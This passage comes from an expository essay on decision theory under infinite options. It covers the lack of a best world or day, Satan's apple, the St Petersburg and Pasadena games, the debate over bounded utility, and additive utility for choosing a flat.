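Leibniz said that God would have created nothing if there were no best world. According to Rubio, most philosophers and theologians now think that any world could have been better. If they are right, a creator, like the wine's owner, has a better alternative to every option. That includes creating nothing, so any objection to creating a world that could have been better also applies to creating none.

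In 1994 the philosopher William Rowe used the lack of a best world to argue against the existence of God. As Rubio summarises it, a God who creates a world that is less than the best must have some standard for which worlds are good enough. If that standard is a utility of 100, a creator who insisted on 200 would have a better standard and so be a better creator, and one who insisted on 300 would be better still. A perfect God would have to be unsurpassable, but no creator is, because there is no best standard.

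Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied that an unsurpassable being can create a surpassable world, because any world that is good enough is permissible. Rowe's inference from a surpassable world to a surpassable creator assumes that a better result, or a higher standard, always indicates a better agent, which the Howard-Snyders deny. That assumption is plausible when an agent could have done its best and settled for less. It is harder to defend when every possible standard would be judged too low because a higher one exists, since the creator could not have avoided the criticism by choosing differently.

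Rubio argues that the lack of a best world leads to a paradox if one also accepts a few modest principles. Suppose the worlds have values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and God may not create the world with value 0.

1. If an option is impermissible, so is any option that is worse. God may therefore not create any world with a negative value.
2. God is necessarily rational and good, and in classical theism a world is possible only if God could create it. All the worlds from 0 downwards are therefore impossible, and they drop off the menu.
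3. The world with value 1 is now the worst on the menu. It is never permissible to take the worst option when there are others, so this world is impermissible, and by the second step it is impossible.
4. The world with value 2 is now the worst, and the same reasoning removes it, then the world with value 3, and so on. No world is possible.

He gives a second version that also applies to the wine. It uses a principle from the economist Amartya Sen, that an option permissible on a menu remains permissible when some of the other options are removed. On a smaller menu of only day 100 and all later days, day 100 is the worst option, so it is impermissible there. It is therefore impermissible on the full menu too, by Sen's principle. The same reasoning applies to every other day, and "never" is already the worst option on the full menu. Anyone who thinks some day is permissible must therefore reject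 either Sen's principle or the ban on taking the worst.

An ε-optimal choice satisfies Sen's principle, because removing options can only lower the supremum, so any remaining option that was within ε of it still is. But it violates the ban on choosing the worst option. With the bounded function and ε = 0.01, the owner may open the bottle on day 100 even when that is the earliest day allowed. Rubio defends the ban because a worst option has nothing to recommend it over the others. That is true, but here day 100 has at most 0.01 less utility than any other day. Much of the ban's appeal comes from menus where the worst option is bad, or where the agent could have chosen the best one.

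Rubio keeps the ban and gives up the assumption that there is some world God may not create. He follows the theologian Marilyn McCord Adams, who held that God has no obligations to creatures. The drawback is that God could permissibly create even a very bad world.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which each step towards disaster seems to have a good reason. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She may stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes finitely many, but must leave for ever if she takes infinitely many. Either way, she eats the slices she takes.

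In Meacham's numerical version, the first slice is half the apple and has utility 1/2, the second is half of what is left and has utility 1/4, and so on. Leaving the Garden has utility −10. Taking nothing therefore has utility 0, taking the first n slices has utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking all of them has utility 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan reasons with Eve as follows.

1. Suppose she takes finitely many of the other slices. Adding slice 1 gives her more apple and she still stays. If she has slices 2 and 3, for example, slice 1 raises her utility from 0.375 to 0.875.
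2. Suppose instead that she takes infinitely many of the others. She must leave anyway, and slice 1 is some consolation. If she has all the others, it raises her utility from −9.5 to −9.
3. So slice 1 is worth taking, whatever else she takes.
4. The same is true of slice 2, slice 3 and every other slice.
5. So she should take them all.

In the first case, Eve has to decide about all the slices at once. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, which looks valid because it works in finite cases. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from your wardrobe, and your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. An outfit without the green trousers can't be best, since swapping them in would improve it, so you should wear them.

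The argument about trousers works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of slices. Any infinite set is worse than taking nothing, and she can improve any finite set by adding a slice. She should not take every slice, even though each one has value, because taking none is better by 9. She is like an owner with bounded utility for the wine. The supremum of her utility is 1, and the first ten slices give her about 0.999.

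### Binding oneself

Now suppose Satan offers the slices one at a time, the first after a minute, the second half a minute later, the third a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Eve can accept or refuse each slice as it comes.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million slices and no others. Arntzenius and colleagues then treat her case like the one where she decides all at once, in which she has many good plans but no best one. They credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each later offer would ruin the commitment. If Eve has a one in ten million chance of taking each slice after the millionth, she will take infinitely many slices with probability 1 over infinitely many offers.

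If Eve can't bind herself, she may still plan to stop after a million slices. But when Satan offers the next one, she does better to take it, provided this choice doesn't affect her later ones. The same is true of every offer. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every slice, even though this gets her expelled. They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice. Adviser 37 can't affect the others. Whatever they do, Eve is better off if he says yes, so he and every other adviser should say yes. On this account, a perfectly rational agent can end up badly off because she can't bind herself to a plan.

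The conclusion depends on counting only what a choice causes, whereas evidential decision theorists also count what it is evidence for. An adviser who thinks that the others reason as he does might take his own refusal as evidence that they will refuse too. The tenth slice is worth only about 0.001, and expulsion is worse than staying by 10. An evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse that slice if taking it raised the probability of expulsion by more than about 1 in 10,000.

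Meacham objects to the appeal to binding. Letting Eve bind herself gives her extra options, which changes the decision she faces, and a theory can't be defended by showing that its followers would do well in a different situation. Omniscience would also be useful, he remarks, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad results for people who aren't omniscient. He grants that if every theory led Eve to disaster unless she could bind herself, the disaster would not count against any of them. But some theories avoid it, such as what he calls cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, whether or not she could have done so. Eve would have wanted to bind herself to something like "take the first 100 slices and stop", so she may stop there.

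Arntzenius and colleagues would object that at slice 101, Eve turns down a piece of apple that would do her no harm, for the sake of a plan that nothing holds her to. Whether that is sensible depends on whether reason applies to each act separately or to whole courses of action, and this example alone doesn't settle which. Cohesive decision theory also permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. "Take the first 101 slices" is an excellent plan too, so she may take slice 101, and then slice 102 for a similar reason. Meacham notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, by contrast, can require an agent to stop where she planned to.

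### Discontinuity at infinity

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) identify a feature that Eve's case shares with several others, which they call *discontinuity at infinity*. Each choice in a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is better than the last, and the sequence approaches a limit choice A, but the utility of A is much lower than the number that the utilities in the sequence approach. Eve's utilities are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which approach 1. The limit of taking more and more slices is taking them all, which has a utility of −9.

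In another of their examples, which Rubio retells, Saint Peter lets a new arrival choose how many days to spend in heaven. She must make one mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook, and she must stay in hell while she does it. Every extra mark is worth making, but if she never stops, she stays in hell for ever. Arntzenius and colleagues also give an example with money. A bank hands a man ten numbered roubles at a time, and each time he must burn the lowest-numbered rouble he has. After n rounds he has 9n roubles. The rounds speed up so that he completes infinitely many within an hour. At the end he has nothing, because he burned rouble n in round n, for every n.

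The extreme value theorem helps explain why these menus lack a best option. If we treat "never" as the limit of opening the wine on later and later days, the menu that includes "never" is compact, so it would have a best option if utility were upper semicontinuous. But utility drops at the limit, so it isn't upper semicontinuous. In the bounded case, the utilities approach 1 and then fall to −1. If never opening the bottle had utility 1, say because the owner came to enjoy possessing it, "never" would be the best option. With the unbounded function, no real number assigned to "never" could make it the best option, because some day would have a higher utility.

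Rubio reports that Bartha and colleagues also show that a weaker rule than "follow a best plan" is enough to lead Eve into the trap. The rule forbids an act whenever some alternative to it belongs to a plan that is better than every plan containing the act. This is still too strong. If Eve refuses slice 3, which is worth 0.125, she must end up below 0.875, however many others she takes. Taking the first three slices gives her 0.875. So the rule forbids her to refuse slice 3 and, by the same calculation, any other slice.

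Eve's preferences also resemble circular ones. Suppose she starts with the whole apple, at −9, and pays a small fee to swap it for no apple. She is then offered the slices one by one, faster and faster, and accepts each because it is an improvement. In the end she has the whole apple again and has lost the fee. Agents with circular preferences can lose money in a similar way, and many philosophers take such losses as proof that circular preferences are irrational. But Eve's preferences are transitive and seem reasonable. Kowalczyk says that Bartha and colleagues suggest her case is a counterexample to arguments of this kind in general.

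Kowalczyk thinks this goes too far, and distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, Eve stays in the Garden throughout the offers and then vanishes from it by magic at one o'clock. Being in the Garden with more and more apple doesn't gradually turn into being outside it, so the outcomes do not approach expulsion, and her menu lacks a limit, like the days in Paradise. In the second, each slice also shortens her stay, from for ever to half past one, then to a quarter past one, and so on. Here the outcomes do approach expulsion, but Eve is willing to give up almost any amount of time in the Garden for a sliver of apple, and Kowalczyk finds it plausible to blame her preferences. Eve does not have such preferences in the original story. If he is right, a sure loss is evidence of irrational preferences only when the menu is compact, so Eve's loss in the first version is not evidence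 that her preferences are irrational.

### A button that can always wait

Utility can also drop at the limit when there are best outcomes. Suppose an immortal agent has a button that she can press once. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day she does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. There are then infinitely many best outcomes, one for each day she could press it. On any day she loses nothing by waiting, because she can press the button the next day instead. But if she always waits, she gets the worst outcome, even though no single day's wait prevented her from getting a best one.

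A rule for breaking ties solves her problem. If she presses the button whenever pressing is at least as good as waiting, she presses it on day 1. Tossing a fair coin each day and pressing the button at the first head also works, because the probability that she never presses it is zero. Neither method solves the problem of the wine. Waiting one more day is strictly better there, so there is no tie to break. If the owner opens the bottle each day with any positive probability p, her expected utility under the unbounded function is 1/p, which is 100 for p = 0.01 and 1,000 for p = 0.001. A smaller positive p is always better, but p = 0 gives her 0, so no probability is best.

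Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man called Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think he was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" and did not. The agent with the button is in a better position than Fred because she can secure the best outcome on any day by pressing it, without needing such an intention.

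If she chooses sensibly each day, she can postpone for ever only by wrongly expecting, day after day, that she will press the button some other time. If she knew on day 1 that she would never press it later, she would see that waiting is worth −10 and pressing is worth 10, and she would press it at once. Eve can take every slice without making such a mistake, because even if she knows from the start that she will take them all, each slice is still worth taking if none of her choices influences another.

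No policy for opening the wine makes sense on every day if the owner correctly foresees what she will do. If she would never open the bottle, she should open it today. If she would open it on one day and, were it still closed, on a later day too, then on the earlier day she should wait for the later one. If she would open it on exactly one day, then were it still closed after that day, she would be wrong to keep waiting. She can still drink the wine, but only on a day when she could have waited for a better one.

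## Gambles worth more than every prize: the St Petersburg game

Opening the ever-better wine has a finite utility whichever day its owner chooses. Some gambles have no finite expected utility, even though every prize they can pay has a finite utility. The best known is the St Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Gabriel Cramer simplified it to coin tosses in 1728, and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in the journal of the St Petersburg academy of sciences in 1738.

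In Cramer's version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He wins 1 coin if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. His expected winnings are infinite, but Cramer thought it absurd to pay an infinite sum to play. He suggested that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. He also suggested that the value of money might rise with its square root, which gives the game an expected utility of about 1.7, the utility of about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm instead of the square root.

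The square root and the logarithm solve the problem only for these prizes, because larger prizes bring it back. If a player's utility is the square root of her money, a prize of 4ⁿ coins gives her 2ⁿ units of utility. Philosophers now therefore state the prizes in units of utility, without specifying what the prizes are.

### The game in units of utility

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | n |
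|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Prize | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 2ⁿ |
| Probability × prize | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows past every finite number, even though the player has a three-in-four chance of winning 4 or less.

The game is also better than any of its prizes. Suppose the organisers stop it after n tosses and award nothing if no head has come up. This shortened game has an expected utility of n. The full game is better because it awards the same prize if a head comes up within n tosses and more if it doesn't. It is therefore better than a guaranteed prize of 1,024, which has the same expected utility as the game that stops after 1,024 tosses. The same reasoning works for every other prize, so whatever the player wins, she would prefer to swap it for another ticket.

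Adding one unit to every prize gives a game that pays 3, 5, 9 and so on, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan calls the Petrograd game. It pays more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, but its expected utility is also infinite, so expected utility ranks the two games as equal. Colyvan compares them by averaging the difference between their prizes, which is 1. His method can fail if some prizes are themselves St Petersburg tickets, because it may then have to subtract infinity from infinity.

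The infinite value depends entirely on very large prizes. If no prize can exceed 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), the first forty tosses still contribute 1 each. They all land tails with probability 1/2⁴⁰, and the prize is then 2⁴⁰, which contributes 1 more, so the expected utility is 41. With a cap of 2⁸⁰, it is 81.

### No best outcome, unbounded utility and infinite expected utility

The table shows the differences between three properties that are easy to confuse: having no best outcome, having unbounded utility, and having lotteries with infinite or undefined expected utility.

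| Utility function | Lotteries allowed | Best outcome? | Bounded? | Some lottery with infinite expected utility? | Some lottery with no expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(n) = 1 − 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | all | no | yes | no | no |
| u(n) = n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | finitely many prizes | no | no | no | no |
| u(n) = n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | all | no | no | yes | no |
| u(x) = x, for every real number x | all | no | no | yes | yes |

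With u(n) = 1 − 1/n there is no best outcome, but every lottery has an expected utility between 0 and 1. For example, if outcome 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility is 1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Even if utility is unbounded, a lottery with finitely many prizes has a finite expected utility, because the average of finitely many finite numbers is finite. A lottery with infinitely many ever-larger prizes can also have a finite expected utility. If a first head on toss n were worth n units instead of 2ⁿ, the expected utility would be 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. The expected utility is infinite only if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for their shrinking probabilities. But if utility has no upper limit and every lottery is allowed, some prizes are worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, so some lottery is at least as good as the St Petersburg game.

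Some lotteries have no expected utility, not even an infinite one. In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the Pasadena game, in which a player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of tosses n, she wins 2ⁿ/n units, and if it takes an even number, she pays 2ⁿ/n. The possible payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

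But the total depends on the order of the terms. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …. Since 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, this equals 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, or about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Nover and Hájek imagine someone who writes each payoff on a card, drops the cards, and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so the order of the cards shouldn't affect its value.

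An example like this needs arbitrarily large losses as well as arbitrarily large gains. If no prize is worth less than 0, the terms add up to the same total in any order, whether that total is finite or infinite.

### What the axioms require

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes. The expected utility of such a lottery is always finite, so the theorem's conditions allow unbounded utility. The essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* uses the name "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis" for the claim that a rational agent also maximises expected utility when there are infinitely many prizes.

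The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims instead that the conditions force utility to be bounded, because continuity excludes prizes of infinite utility. Continuity does exclude such prizes, but utilities can all be finite and still have no upper bound, just as every whole number is finite and there is no largest one. To see why continuity excludes an infinite prize, suppose an agent prefers $2 to $1 and is offered a gamble that pays either the infinite prize or $1. Continuity requires some probability of the prize that makes her indifferent between the gamble and $2. No such probability exists, because any positive chance of the prize makes the gamble better than $2, while a zero chance leaves her with $1, which is worse.

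Continuity fails once the agent can also get a St Petersburg ticket. She prefers the ticket to 4 for certain, and 4 to 2. Continuity therefore requires that some positive chance p of the ticket, with 2 otherwise, be as good as 4 for certain. But even p = 1/1,000,000 is too high. A game that stops after ten million tosses is worth ten million, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 10, and the full game is better still. The same argument rules out any smaller p, using a longer game. An agent who satisfies continuity for infinite lotteries too, and prefers the full game to its shortened versions, must therefore have bounded utility.

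She could also restrict the lotteries. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, uses a condition called truncation-continuity to extend the classical theorems to unbounded utility. His approach covers normal distributions and any others with a finite mean, which the St Petersburg game lacks.

The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, agents choose between acts, and any assignment of outcomes to states of the world counts as an act. His axioms also ensure that there are events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility has no upper limit, some acts therefore resemble the St Petersburg game. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded, because preferences over such acts would violate the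 axioms.

1. Let f be the St Petersburg game, and let g be the same game except that a head on the first toss pays 3 instead of 2.
2. By Savage's sure-thing principle, g is better than f, because it pays more if the first toss lands heads and the same otherwise.
3. But f is better than every prize that g can pay, by the argument about shortened games.
4. Savage's last axiom implies that if f is at least as good as every outcome g could yield, f is at least as good as g. This contradicts the second step.

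With bounded utility, the third step fails because the value of f is a finite average of its prizes' utilities. At least one prize is therefore at least as good as f.

*Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, accepts that Savage's axioms imply the bound but regards this as a flaw in them. It proposes weaker axioms that allow unbounded utility but still construct probability and utility in the same way. The bound is only as compelling as the axioms about infinite acts that imply it.

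### Arguments for bounded utility

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues retell it with a street gambler called Ivan, who tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows what a player gains or loses on his first four bets.

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
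|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

The list is endless, and each bet loses one dollar more than the previous bet wins. (Bet 5 loses 46 if the first tail comes on toss 4.) A player who values every dollar equally likes each bet. If she takes them all, she loses a dollar whenever the first tail comes. Bet 1 costs her a dollar if tails never comes up, so she loses a dollar in every case and Ivan needn't toss the coin. Bounded utility protects her. Each bet has to offer more than twice the gain of the one before, and eventually the extra money has too little utility to make up for the possible loss.

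Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the player's preferences are inconsistent. The bets' expected gains add up to 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2, although taking all the bets loses 1 for certain. For finitely many bets, the expected gain of the set is the sum of the separate expected gains, but this need not hold for infinitely many. So the player can like each bet and still refuse the whole set, just as Eve can value each slice of Satan's apple without wanting them all. They conclude that Dutch books with infinitely many bets are no evidence of irrationality.

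They also construct a similar loss for a group of people with bounded utility. Ivan splits each bet into bets that risk only a dollar, and offers each of these to a different person. Everyone gets a favourable bet, but the group loses a dollar to Ivan. But no individual faces a certain loss, so the example doesn't show that a single agent with bounded utility would fall into McGee's trap.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an argument that needs only two decisions. Lin values every dollar equally and has a St Petersburg ticket, A, with prizes in dollars. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 and a similar ticket, B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50, so it seems worthwhile. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. A is worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so she goes home without swapping, $50 poorer.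 She would have done the same whatever B had paid.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle covers any division of the possibilities into a list of cases, possibly infinite, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some case, it must be better overall. Lin prefers A given any particular result for B, and she prefers B given any particular result for A. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

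Lin's problem is harder to dismiss than McGee's Dutch book, because Eve could improve on any of her good plans, whereas Lin could have stayed at home, and no other plan was sure to be better than that. To the objection that each of Lin's choices was reasonable and only the combination was bad, Russell and Isaacs reply that the same excuse would work for agents who violate Savage's original principle, which covers only finite lists of cases. Anyone who accepts the usual arguments for that principle needs a reason to reject them when the list is infinite.

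They do not conclude that utility must be a bounded real number. The principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline, so it excludes any agent whose utilities are real numbers without an upper limit. But it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another, provided there is no endless series of such steps upwards.

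Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that a utility function exists or that preferences are complete or transitive. He starts with an outcome X₀, called "nothing", and prizes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. A coin toss between nothing and X₂ is therefore better than X₁ for certain, a coin toss between nothing and X₄ is better than X₂ for certain, and so on. He then considers a lottery that yields nothing with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on.

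1. Replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and X₁, and replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize. Every replacement is an improvement.
2. If every part of a lottery improves, the lottery improves. Christiano calls this principle Dominance, and applies it to lotteries with infinitely many parts.
3. In the new lottery, half of all the probability goes to nothing. X₁ gets half of the original 1/2, which is 1/4, X₂ gets half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on.
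4. These are the probabilities we started with, so the lottery is better than itself.

If there are arbitrarily bad outcomes too, even a weaker form of Dominance leads to a contradiction. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first two prizes contribute 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 to the expected value, and every later pair also contributes a negative amount, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if we count the first prize separately, it contributes 0.5, the next two contribute −0.75 + 1.125 = 0.375, and every later pair also contributes a positive amount, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

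Christiano thinks that giving up unbounded utility is the easiest solution, though he grants that people can't simply choose what they care about. He suggests that anyone committed to unbounded utility should give up representing uncertainty by probabilities. A reader of his post proposes a milder solution: keep unbounded utility but allow only lotteries in which extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. Finite mixtures of these lotteries can still be allowed. Like Wakker's restriction to finite means, this avoids the contradiction, but the agent then has no preferences about a St Petersburg ticket if someone offers her one.

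### Arguments against bounded utility

Bounded utility makes very large differences count for almost nothing. Suppose an agent can save N people from death, and her utility is N/(N + 1,000,000), which is always below 1. Saving a billion people has utility 0.9990, and saving two billion has utility 0.9995, so the second billion adds about as much utility as the first 500 people. Like the wine's owner with bounded utility, she would refuse to exchange saving two billion for certain for a gamble with a 0.1% risk of saving nobody, however many people she might save by winning. A different bounded function could give the second billion more weight, but it would give similar results at larger numbers.

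McGee himself found this hard to accept. According to Russell and Isaacs, he argued that a bound would require us to choose a Snickers bar today over a thousand years of bliss that began far enough in the future. The argument assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds.

Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of Methuselah, who wants a longer life. For any probability above zero, he prefers that chance of extra years to a certain dollar if the number of years is large enough. His utility must be unbounded, but his preferences seem coherent. Russell and Isaacs agree that the preferences seem fine, but they are unsure what to think because such preferences also lead to problems like Lin's.

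Another way to avoid an infinite expected utility is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, proposed ignoring any probability of 1/10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and ignores it. The St Petersburg game would then be worth 13, since a first head on toss 14 has a probability of 1/16,384. But a rule like this can exclude every possible outcome. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below 1/10,000, yet one of them must come up.

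In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that bounded utility changes how we rank finite options in order to solve a technical problem with infinite ones. He proposes using the hyperreal numbers instead, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. In his system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. The St Petersburg game is therefore worth ω if we add its terms in the order of the tosses. A half chance of a ticket is worth ω/2, and the Petrograd game is worth infinitesimally less than ω + 1, so these gambles no longer all have the same value.

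Hyperreal values don't solve every problem. Russell and Isaacs had already objected to theories of this kind. Suppose you have a guaranteed outcome worth exactly ω. The game always pays a finite prize, so keeping this outcome is sure to be better than swapping it for a ticket, even though both are worth ω. Continuity also fails, because any ordinary positive chance of ω is infinitely valuable. Lin would still regret her journey, and Christiano's contradictions remain because they don't depend on which numbers we use.

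Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, identify another problem with unbounded utility. An agent may have to value two gambles differently even if they give the same prizes the same probabilities. For example, suppose a St Petersburg ticket S pays s, and the payoffs of two other tickets, H and T, depend on s and a separate fair coin toss. H pays 2 on heads and 2s on tails, while T pays 2s on heads and 2 on tails. Like S, each pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. But H and T together always pay 2 + 2s, which is 2 more than two copies of S. The pair is therefore better than two copies of S, although it should be no better if H and T are each exactly as good as S.

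The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because no bank is large enough to pay every prize. Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that even a tiny probability that the offer is genuine gives the offer infinite expected utility. Similarly, an option with any chance of leading to the Pasadena game has no expected utility.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real choices may have this problem. He considers moral views that add up the value of all lives, whenever they occur, and rank options by the expected total. His argument uses a speculative model of the distant future in which life spreads into clusters too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found another, and an average year in a cluster is as likely to be bad as good. In this model, very large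 totals, both good and bad, are likely enough that the expected total is undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on the chance that someone will one day play the Pasadena game, since it may be reasonable to give that a probability of zero.

Wilkinson argues that if the model has any positive probability, the expected value of every option is undefined, and these moral views can never rank one option above another. Using a bounded function of the total would restore an expected value, but he does not think a bound is necessary. He describes a stronger extension of expected value theory that may be able to compare such options while remaining neutral about risk.

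## Choosing a flat: how one number summarises many features

Someone looking for a flat may care about its rent, size, commute and light. A utility function must sum up all these features in one real number. If her preferences are complete and transitive, one number per flat is enough to rank the flats, but much of the information about their features is lost.

### Counting comparisons

A renter choosing among 100 flats has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs to compare. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that a list of pairwise preferences becomes cumbersome when there are many options, so decision theorists look for numbers to replace it. If each flat gets one number, 100 numbers replace the 4,950 comparisons. When another flat comes on the market, the renter needs one more number instead of 100 more comparisons.

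She doesn't need to compare every pair of flats. If she prefers flat 1 to flat 2 and flat 2 to flat 3, then by transitivity she prefers flat 1 to flat 3. She can rank all 100 flats with at most 573 comparisons by adding them to a ranked list one at a time. She compares each new flat with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until she finds its place.

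But she may want to rank every flat she could come across. With four features at five levels each, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible flats and 195,000 pairs of flats. With ten features there are almost ten million possible flats, so even one number per flat is too many. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, note that critics of probability theory make the same "too many numbers" complaint, and that the remedy in both cases is to find independent features.

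### Adding up the features

The simplest remedy is to give each level of each feature a number and add them up. Decision theorists call a utility function of this form additive. It needs only 20 numbers for the 625 flats, and the renter's might be these:

| | Worst | | | | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | 1,400: 0 | 1,300: 10 | 1,200: 20 | 1,100: 30 | 1,000: 40 |
| Size in m² | 30: 0 | 40: 12 | 50: 20 | 60: 26 | 70: 30 |
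| Commute in minutes | 60: 0 | 45: 8 | 30: 15 | 20: 18 | 10: 20 |
| Light | dark: 0 | dim: 4 | fair: 7 | good: 9 | excellent: 10 |

A flat with a rent of 1,100, an area of 50 m², a 45-minute commute and excellent light has a utility of 30 + 20 + 8 + 10 = 68. Only 15 of the 20 numbers depend on her preferences, because setting each worst level to 0 and the best flat to 100 is just a choice of scale.

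Bouyssou and Pirlot say that it makes no sense to find such numbers by asking how important each feature is. Rent contributes up to 40 points here because rents range from 1,000 to 1,400. If every rent were between 1,000 and 1,050, rent would make a difference of at most 5 points, though the renter would care about money as much as before.

They describe a better method, which resembles measuring a length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. The rod is the difference between a rent of 1,100 and one of 1,000. The renter says what size would make a flat at 1,100 exactly as good as a 30 m² flat at 1,000, other things being equal. If she says 38 m², the step from 30 to 38 m² is worth one rod. She then says that 50 m² at 1,100 would be as good as 38 m² at 1,000, and that 70 m² at 1,100 would be as good as 50 m² at 1,000. The three steps are worth the same to her, although they add 8,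 12 and 20 m², so each extra square metre matters less to her as flats get larger.

An advantage of the method is that each question involves only two features. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, report that people have difficulty considering more than five or six at once.

### When adding works

Adding works only if the renter's preferences have a property called mutual preferential independence. This means that, for any set of features, her ranking of flats that differ only in those features does not depend on the levels of the other features. For example, if she prefers a 20-minute commute at 1,100 to a 60-minute commute at 1,000 when both flats are 50 m² and dark, she must also prefer it when both are 50 m² and bright. If she would work from home in a bright flat, she may prefer the cheaper of the two bright flats,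 and the condition fails even though she always prefers a lower rent and a shorter commute, other things being equal.

The condition is necessary because features that two flats share add the same amount to both totals and so cancel out. Whether it is also sufficient depends on how finely the features vary. Gérard Debreu published a theorem on additive utility in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook is a standard reference. Bouyssou and Pirlot's version of the theorem assumes that at least three features matter and that the levels are fine enough for the renter to find exact matches like those above. A complete and transitive ranking then has an additive utility function exactly when it satisfies mutual preferential independence and enough equal steps can cover any gap between two levels. The last requirement excludes features with absolute priority over others. With only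 two features, a further condition on indifference is necessary.

With a few coarse levels, independence isn't enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a counterexample with two features at three levels each. Applied to size and light, it ranks nine flats from 1 (best) to 9 (worst):

| | Bright | Average | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Small | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Larger is better in every column, and brighter is better in every row, so the ranking satisfies independence. But consider three of the comparisons it contains:

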